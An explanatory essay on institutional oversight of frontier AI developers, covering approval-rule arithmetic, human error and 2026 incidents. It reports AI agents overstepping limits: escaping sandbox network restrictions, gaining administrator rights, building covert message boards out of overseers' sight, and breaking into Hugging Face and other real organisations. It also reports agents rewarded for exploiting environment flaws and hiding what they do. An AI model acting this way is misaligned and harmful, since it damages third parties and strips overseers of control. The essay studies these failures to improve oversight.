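# Supervising those who control powerful AI: guardrails and institutions with several overseers

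## The problem of one person or body controlling powerful AI

A few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. Their leaders, and the governments with authority over them, decide what the models may do, who can use them and when a new one is ready. Supervising these people is a separate task from making the models safe. The aim of supervision, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put it in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, is that "no single human, no single corporation and no single government" should be able to abuse the power of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the expense of the common good. Bengio uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task.

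Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, distinguishes a technical problem from a coordination problem, which he also calls "the politics of AI". The technical problem is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably behave as its developers intend. The coordination problem would survive a complete technical solution, because a perfectly obedient system would still carry out foolish instructions or help its owner rig an election. Perfect coordination would make the technical solution less urgent, Bengio argues, because humanity could then refuse every experiment with a real risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI. However, he does not expect billions of people with separate interests to coordinate that well.

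In an Aspen Institute essay, Bengio (2024) asks who will control the power of AI and to what ends, and separately whether humans can control machines smarter than themselves. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political question. He explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

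### Mistake, abuse and loss of control

Powerful AI can cause harm in several ways, and institutions are better placed to guard against some than others. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) distinguishes three cases by what the operator intends and whose goals conflict. In a mistake, the operator means no harm but the system does something unintended, such as discriminating against women. In abuse, the system carries out the harm the operator intends, such as fraud or a cyberattack. In loss of control, the system pursues goals that neither its operator nor society shares.

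People in charge of powerful AI err through poor information, bias or pressure, and some exploit their position. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people "may be greedy or malicious or have very false beliefs". His example of excessive risk is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A controller can also make a different kind of mistake by asking for the wrong thing and getting exactly that.

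Mistakes and abuse both involve a human decision, which a second person can question or forbid. Institutions can act against loss of control only through the human decisions that come before it: whether to train the system, connect it to the internet or release it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Institutional control depends on technical control, because a committee's vote to stop a system has no effect if the system can resist shutdown.

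In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors alongside loss of control and the concentration of power among strong ones. The obvious way to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists is to let very few people hold it, which can concentrate power. Bengio had already acknowledged in his 2023 article that licensing rules and limits on open release could leave whoever controls the few permitted laboratories with "dangerously excessive power".

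### The case against a single point of failure

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its breakdown brings down the whole system. Bengio applies the idea to AI companies in *For true AI governance*, published in the Financial Times after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in November 2023. He considers the possible owners of a frontier laboratory and finds a problem with each. A company that answers to shareholders will neglect costs that fall on everyone else, as oil and gas firms did with the climate. A nonprofit may not resist investors either, since those at OpenAI had a great deal of influence. A government that nationalised the laboratories could use them for authoritarian ends or for war.

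Bengio concludes that oversight has to include a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community. These are stakeholders, meaning groups that AI affects or that are responsible for it. A multi-stakeholder body gives several of them seats or votes so that none decides alone. Elsewhere Bengio extends the idea to company boards and to a network of public laboratories in several democracies.

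A second argument concerns the quality of decisions. Bengio grants that dictators may act faster, but says they are overconfident in their own reading of events. He compares them to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which selects the one explanation that best fits the data. He sees democratic decisions as more like Bayesian inference, which keeps every plausible explanation and weighs each by its probability. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70 per cent chance that a new model is harmless and a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Someone who considers only the likelier explanation releases it, while someone who weighs both probably waits because of the 30 per cent chance of disaster.

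The analogy describes an ideal committee. In practice, five members who have all read the same briefing from the developer may not form independent opinions, and if the briefing is wrong, they can all make the same mistake. This is a shared failure, an error that several checkers make because they rely on the same evidence, money or assumptions.

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos, a model it had built that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It cautiously limited access to a small group of firms so that they could repair vital systems first. The first companies it chose were all American, and the Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international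 cooperation*). He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions.

### Four families of guardrail

A guardrail is a social, legal, political or economic arrangement that limits what a person or organisation can do with AI. (Engineers also use the word for content filters inside a model, which are something else.) Guardrails are much older than AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty mechanisms for saying no, and everyday examples of all four families are among them:

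- **Social:** on a Toyota production line, any worker who sees a fault can pull the andon cord and stop production, and nobody may punish the worker for it.
- **Legal:** in Britain's MOT test, someone with no interest in whether the owner drives today inspects the car, and the law keeps a car that fails off the road.
- **Political:** under the English Bill of Rights of 1689 the Crown cannot levy money without Parliament's consent, so a legislature can stop a policy by refusing to pay for it.
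- **Economic:** a bank may lend only so many times its own capital. It publishes the ratio, an outsider checks it, and the supervisor steps in if the bank falls below the line.

The families overlap, since the law sets the capital ratio. Each example depends on something that may be missing in AI. The cord works because the worker can see the fault, and the MOT works because testers know what a sound brake looks like. The paper presents its list as illustrative, not as evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

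### The parts of supervision

*Who Can Say No?* says control requires identifiable people or institutions that can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for it if they fail to act when they should. Warning, auditing and publishing a report do not meet this standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure to connect them.

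AI developers both build their models and make the decisions about them. Outsiders do some of the checking. Independent evaluators test models, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like that of staff. Investors could take risk into account when they value a developer, but in the authors' view they more often reward speed. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or the use of a model, rather than just to advise or publish. As far as the authors can see, no laboratory has described who outside the company holds this power.

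Governments hold some control over powerful AI. According to the European Commission, the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, fine providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, and have them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The United States stopped two models in June 2026. Both powers act on who can obtain a model, so they apply more readily to release and use than to training.

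A supervisory institution is a body with the standing task of checking others' decisions about AI. It must be able to see what is happening, judge whether it is dangerous, order a stop, enforce that order and hear appeals against it. The American case of June 2026 shows how unevenly these abilities can develop.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. It is hard to assess how well officials judged that warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend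 access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not easily test it because the government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared.

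Stopping and enforcing took less than a day, but the legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Appeal was the weakest part. A customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Meanwhile, Bove (2026) reports that the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, and that four days later Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, after what the commerce secretary described as two weeks of work with the company. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it follows a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal,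 and a public record of every override with a name and a reason.

The European arrangement is nearly the reverse, with a detailed procedure but less evidence that it can be enforced. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can open a structured dialogue before it demands anything, and that the Commission can make a provider's promises binding. The strongest measures are withdrawal and recall. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) considers such a remark new in connection with actual incidents. But the unit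 that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop remains only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

Even people with full access may fail to recognise a problem in time. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July.

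### What checks cost, and who gains from the delay

Supervision takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer that pauses while its rivals carry on could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Whoever takes the lead might be less careful or an authoritarian state. In April 2026, according to Nolan, Bengio estimated that the leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind the American ones. If that is right, a review of a few weeks would use up little of the American lead, but a year-long review would erase it.

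On delay, Bengio replies that he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than gamble with everyone's life and freedom. On China, he points out that an AI beyond human control would not be confined by borders, so both sides would lose if either built one. This second reply is strong if the danger is loss of control, but much weaker if the danger is abuse, because a rival government with a superior AI that obeyed it would not see building it as a mistake. Bengio calls the competition a "tragic dilemma", and he worries that fear of the adversary will prevail because it is the more familiar danger.

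The supervisor may itself be the worse actor. Bengio's FAQ considers the objection that fear of catastrophe could lead to a government that monitors every keyboard. He agrees that avoiding this will take hard work, and answers that such a government would lack the checks needed for wise decisions about AI. That is a reason to supervise the supervisor too. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "There is no last checker, only the next one". In June 2026 one department took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without publishing its reasons. A body with sole authority to order a stop is a single point of failure. It can also be captured and come to serve the companies it oversees, or one faction, instead of the public.

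The proposal addresses the race between laboratories by starting with publication, which slows nobody down. Each laboratory would publish who can stop what, and binding stops would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed up. This protects the first to sign from losing ground to other signatories, but not to a developer that never signs. The proposal relies on statute to cover such developers, with the acknowledged limit that a statute reaches only as far as a country's borders.

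## How the people in charge go wrong

Psychologists and accident investigators described the main causes of human error long before frontier AI models existed. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on students or from single disasters, so it is a better guide to which errors the head of an AI company is likely to make than to how often.

### Wishful reasoning

People tend to find evidence stronger when it supports a conclusion they stand to gain from. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the case file from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and the pair then tried to settle.

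Students playing plaintiff and defendant read the same case file and guessed what the judge would award. When they knew their role before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed. Both groups had the same incentives when they bargained, so the difference came from how they had read the evidence. In a 1997 follow-up, the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, and the failure rate fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

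These experiments involved only a few dollars, but *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines decisions with larger stakes: the homes that 400 managers in the mortgage securities business bought and sold for themselves before the 2008 financial crisis. It found that, on average, these managers did not sell in time or buy more cautiously than lawyers and stock analysts with no link to housing. Managers who saw the crash coming would presumably have protected their own savings. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that they expected a crash and lied about it, though it doesn't prove that their pay caused their optimism.

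An executive who promises a launch date before the safety results arrive already has a stake in what they show, like the students who knew their role before they opened the file.

### Agreement in a close group

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in 1972 to describe how close-knit groups think when their members value agreement above realistically weighing the alternatives. His best-known case was President Kennedy's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The theory has not held up especially well. Janis picked decisions he already knew had ended badly, and later laboratory tests have not consistently found that closer groups make worse decisions.

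The evidence that people go along with a unanimous group is firmer. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked 123 male students which of three lines matched a fourth. Each sat among actors who gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds, and the students followed them on about 37 per cent of those rounds. Students who answered alone almost never erred. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, students erred about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group.

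In 1996, Bond and Smith pooled 133 experiments like Asch's and found that conformity in the United States had declined since his time. But when Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 with 210 participants, the error rate was 33 per cent. Paying people for correct answers lowered it only to 25 per cent. These participants were strangers comparing the lengths of lines. Colleagues who depend on each other and own shares in the same company have more to lose by dissenting, though they also have more reason to care about the answer.

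### Growing used to warning signs

On the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage. But the shuttle had come home safely, so engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, judged the risk acceptable. They made the same judgment again as more flights came back with damaged seals.

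The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on records and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but their idea of a normal flight had shifted a little each time. She called this gradual shift the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger at any temperature below 53°F, the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and overruled their engineers. The air temperature at launch was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people on board died.

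The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found a plain error of reasoning. The managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged seals, where no pattern stood out. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the twenty or so warmer ones. Everyone in the discussion relied on the same incomplete comparison, so adding participants would not have helped unless one of them had asked for the data on undamaged flights.

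Vaughan studied one disaster and knew how it ended, so her book can't show how many other accepted anomalies never hurt anyone. But a second case at the same agency supports her. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing, and investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which they had usable pictures.

### Responsibility spread thin

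In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played them a recording of another participant having a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four other people were listening too. If five people in the second situation act independently, the chance that at least one of them goes for help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. Five watchers who each count on the others are then no more likely to get help than one who knows that nobody else is watching.

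Later work narrowed the finding. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,700 participants, found a weaker effect when the emergency was clearly dangerous. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues published a study of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and a larger crowd made help more likely. People in a street can see the danger and each other, whereas Darley and Latané's students could see neither. Company staff who each notice one odd alert on a screen, and don't know who else has seen it, are in a position closer to that of the students.

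### The effects of holding power

The evidence that power itself distorts judgement is the weakest of the five. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall a time when they held power over someone, or a time when someone held power over them. The students then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The sample was so small that this difference amounts to only a handful of drawings.

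Related research has failed to replicate. In a 2010 study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that standing in an expansive pose changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect, and Carney later disowned the result.

Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual power over money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders divided sums between themselves and their followers, and could choose options that raised their own share while shrinking the total. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice abused their position more. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them as the game went on. This was a laboratory game that concerned abuse more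 than error, but it is still a reason to be careful about appointing someone trustworthy and then leaving them unsupervised.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

One AI failure is documented in enough detail to look for these mechanisms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but they could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

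The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. The agents went on to use the service as a message board, although most of them were supposed to work in isolation. On 26 May an agent used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or what the messages meant. Responsibility seems to have been too divided, because the leaders who had to decide what to do had not seen the warning signs noticed by a team that wasn't responsible for the decision.

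OpenAI had a second chance to intervene on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert that day, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. The most likely explanation for the decision is what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, since agents had been misbehaving in tests for weeks and nobody outside had come to harm. How negligent the decision was depends partly on how many false alarms the same staff had dealt with that month. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

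The run continued until Artifactory failed on 4 July. The security team then blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board as a side effect. Tests resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. By 8 July the agents had built a new board. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the following days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, but the company did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July.

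OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* partly explains why people took so long to understand what the break-in meant. The company at first saw it mainly as a security issue. On that view, closing the hole solves the problem. But if the agents keep looking for holes, they will move on to another when one is closed, as they did within days of the restart.

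Staff had also raised concerns. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a story by New York Times reporters in The Straits Times, two employees emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees, who remain anonymous, say that no extra security followed. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the account is right, this step most resembles wishful reasoning, because the executives settled a question about monitoring by looking at the release date. It also shows that they had the power to dismiss the warning without having to address it.

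A reviewer with no stake in the schedule, knowledge of the May sightings and the authority to stop the work could have made a difference at particular moments. On 27 June, the reviewer could have asked why isolated agents were exchanging messages at all. Before the restart on 7 July, the reviewer could have insisted on an explanation of what the agents had been doing, as well as a repair. Both occasions came before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. The reviewer could also have questioned the test itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the Hugging Face intrusion were among those 198. But a reviewer whom the security team had briefed on an outage and a faulty credential would probably have approved the restart too.

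On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly with Bengio as co-chair, published its first brief on a specific topic, which was about this incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that cybersecurity basics were overlooked and safeguards lag behind capabilities. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents, and it did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control. It also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, as its *AI Agents, Misalignment and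 the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel blamed the wrong party, because the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their view, agents take harmful shortcuts when they have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no enforced rules. They would rather hold the company liable than treat its conduct as a technical mystery. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, which partly supports this argument. People chose that training, the test and the restart. But a supervisor who saw only careless security would have asked for tighter security, and OpenAI had just tightened it when the agents got out again.

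### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, of Claude models getting online from an outside contractor's test environment and breaking into the live systems of real organisations. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe the first three in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. A contractor had accidentally connected the environment to the internet, and the models stole data from one company and planted malware in another. Nobody noticed the break-ins for months.

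The four cases were among 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person nearly twelve working years, so it is unsurprising that human readers missed the four. An automated search can cover that many, but somebody has to decide to run it and specify what to look for. Anthropic's staff had the evidence for months but had no reason to doubt that the tests were sealed off. This was another shared failure, because the contractor and the company both relied on that assumption. A second reviewer could easily have caught the error by checking the network connection before the first test, without reading any transcripts.

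Hadfield and Freedman, who runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, say that the public knows of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's cases but less true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had found and announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. The public still depended on OpenAI to learn whose agents were responsible. Victims may notice a break-in, but outsiders are much less likely to notice a weakness in a test that has not yet hurt anyone.

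### Competition between companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction. The leaders held that none of them could slow down alone.

Suppose that two companies are each about to release a model. Three more months of tests would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Being first to market is worth 100 to a company, being second is worth 20, and a tie is worth 60 to each. An accident costs the company that causes it 200. Subtracting the expected cost of an accident gives one company these results:

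| | Rival runs the tests | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company runs the tests** | 56 | 16 |
| **Company skips them** | 80 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, skipping pays better. Both companies skip and get 40 each, though both would have preferred to test and get 56.

A more conscientious leader might count an accident as twice as bad, at 400. Skipping the tests is still better for this leader, by 60 to 52 if the rival tests and by 20 to 12 if the rival skips. Only a leader who weighs an accident at more than 500 will choose to test. That leader then comes second, and the less careful rival releases its model with the same 10 per cent risk of an accident. Good character therefore changes who wins but does little to reduce the danger. It may even speed up the race, because a leader who thinks the rival is reckless has a moral reason to win. Every leader can believe this about the others,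 and the experiments on wishful reasoning suggest that most will.

There are reasons to discount the leaders' claim that "we cannot slow down alone." It is a convenient belief for a company, and OpenAI did slow down alone for a while after the July incident, delaying some of its largest training runs and the release of its Astra model. The example also assumes that a few months decide the race, which is less likely if one company is well ahead or if customers pay for reliability. Still, OpenAI slowed down only after its agents had broken into another company and state attorneys general were already asking questions.

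Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which bind the company for years. A company with commitments this large needs revenue from new models, regardless of what its leaders think about the pace of development.

Staff see the conflict too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, stayed, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. In November, employees of both companies accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic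 researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays a report by Axios.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that this "is not a story about the people", and the example supports them. A new chief executive would face the same numbers in the table. Those numbers change only if somebody can make both companies wait, or can make skipping the tests do a company more harm than good.

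## What extra decision-makers change: the arithmetic of approval rules

Anyone who can make a company wait for permission must also choose an approval rule, which sets how many of the people asked must agree before an action may go ahead. A stricter rule stops more of the dangerous releases, but also more of the harmless ones. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this trade-off for investment projects, and their formulas also fit any other yes-or-no decision by people who sometimes get it wrong.

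### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, imagine projects that are either good or bad, and managers who can't always tell which. The managers approve good projects more often than bad ones, and they tell each other only yes or no. In a hierarchy, every manager has to approve a project. In a polyarchy, one manager's approval is enough, and a project that one manager turns down goes to the next.

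A hypothetical reviewer of AI releases passes an unsafe release 20 per cent of the time and blocks a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If two such reviewers form a hierarchy, a release needs both approvals. An unsafe release then gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time and a safe one 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so the hierarchy blocks 19 per cent of safe releases. If the two form a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, they pass 36 per cent of unsafe releases and block only 1 per cent of safe ones.

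Sah and Stiglitz choose between a polyarchy and a hierarchy by looking only at split decisions, because both give the same result when the reviewers agree. Suppose that 5 per cent of releases are unsafe. Out of 1,000 releases, the reviewers will disagree about 171 of the 950 safe ones and 16 of the 50 unsafe ones. A polyarchy approves all 187 of these, while a hierarchy blocks them. The hierarchy is therefore better if approving an unsafe release does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (171 divided by 16).

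### Requiring k approvals out of n

Most committees fall between these extremes. Suppose that n reviewers each approve a release with probability p, independently of each other, and that it goes ahead if at least k of them approve. The chance that one particular group of j reviewers approves and the rest refuse is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(n, j) ways to choose a group of j people out of n. Adding up every outcome with k or more approvals gives the chance that the release goes ahead:

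A(p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

This formula gives both error rates. The committee passes an unsafe release with probability A(0.2), since each reviewer approves an unsafe release 20 per cent of the time. It blocks a safe one with probability 1 − A(0.9). Under majority rule with three reviewers, A(0.2) is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 (exactly two approvals) plus 0.2³ (three approvals), or 10.4 per cent.

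| Rule | Unsafe releases passed | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Three reviewers deciding by majority approve fewer unsafe releases and block fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates unsafe releases, but it blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. If 5 per cent of releases are unsafe, unanimity beats a majority only when an unsafe release does more than about 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. This is because the two rules differ only when the vote is two to one in favour, and about 48 safe releases get that vote for every unsafe one.

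The same calculation shows when even a unanimous vote is not enough. Releases that all three reviewers approve include about one unsafe release for every 1,731 safe ones. If an unsafe release would do more than 1,731 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the three should not be able to approve anything until they have better tests or more reviewers join them. Someone who believes that a bad release could kill millions of people could reasonably think the harm ratio is that high.

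Requiring four approvals out of five is better than requiring three out of three on both counts, because the larger committee can tolerate one mistaken objector. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz show that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals rises, but by less than the number of new members. They also show that majority rule is best when reviewers make both errors equally often and a project picked at random would break even. A committee should lean towards a stricter rule if bad projects cost more than good ones bring in and its members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one.

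If reviews took no time or money, enough reviewers in the right arrangement could make almost perfect decisions. One such arrangement is a polyarchy of hierarchies, in which a release is approved if every member of at least one team approves it. Two teams of two reviewers would pass 7.8 per cent of unsafe releases and block 3.6 per cent of safe ones. Both error rates are again lower than a single reviewer's.

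But reviews take money and time. In a hierarchy, senior reviewers see only what their juniors have approved, so they waste little effort on obviously bad projects. A committee whose members all review everything at once does more work but finishes sooner, which matters to a developer with a rival close behind. If each review takes two weeks, three reviewers in sequence need six weeks to approve a release, while a committee needs two weeks.

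The 1985 paper also considers who appoints the reviewers. In its model, each member of a polyarchy chooses their own successor, but the head of a hierarchy chooses both their own successor and their subordinate's. Hierarchies more often end up with two competent people or two incompetent ones, while polyarchies more often end up with one of each. Sah and Stiglitz argue that if average performance is the same, a society that dislikes risk should prefer the polyarchy. A chief executive who appoints the company's safety reviewers creates the hierarchical pattern, so if the executive has poor judgement, the reviewers probably will too.

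### When anyone can act alone

Several frontier developers, each free to release its own model, form a polyarchy. If ten of them independently judged the same unsafe technology, each with the invented reviewer's 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that this problem arises even when everyone cares only about the common good. If any one of them can take an action and each follows their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the developer that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimated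 the danger.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a norm against acting alone as a remedy. According to Schubert (2022), members of a group can follow this norm by deciding together, talking to the others before acting, or deferring to what most of them believe.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and objects to people using the argument to stop others from acting. The any-one rule has the advantage of blocking only 0.1 per cent of safe releases in the example. It suits acts that usually help and do little damage when they go wrong, such as publishing a flaw in a safety test. The curse also applies to vetoes. Under a unanimity rule, each reviewer can block a release alone, and ten reviewers would block 65 per cent of safe releases.

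Unlike in the theoretical model, developers' AI systems are not identical, and one company's release does not always make another's restraint pointless. The argument is therefore strongest when a capability is dangerous as soon as anyone releases it, for example when someone publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an AI system that can help people make a biological weapon.

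### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as a committee grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The members must all be equally likely to be right, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent in their errors. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a committee of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a committee of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding members makes the majority less reliable, and in a committee of 101 it is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

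A secret ballot does not make errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other may still fail together because they read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot, noisy room.

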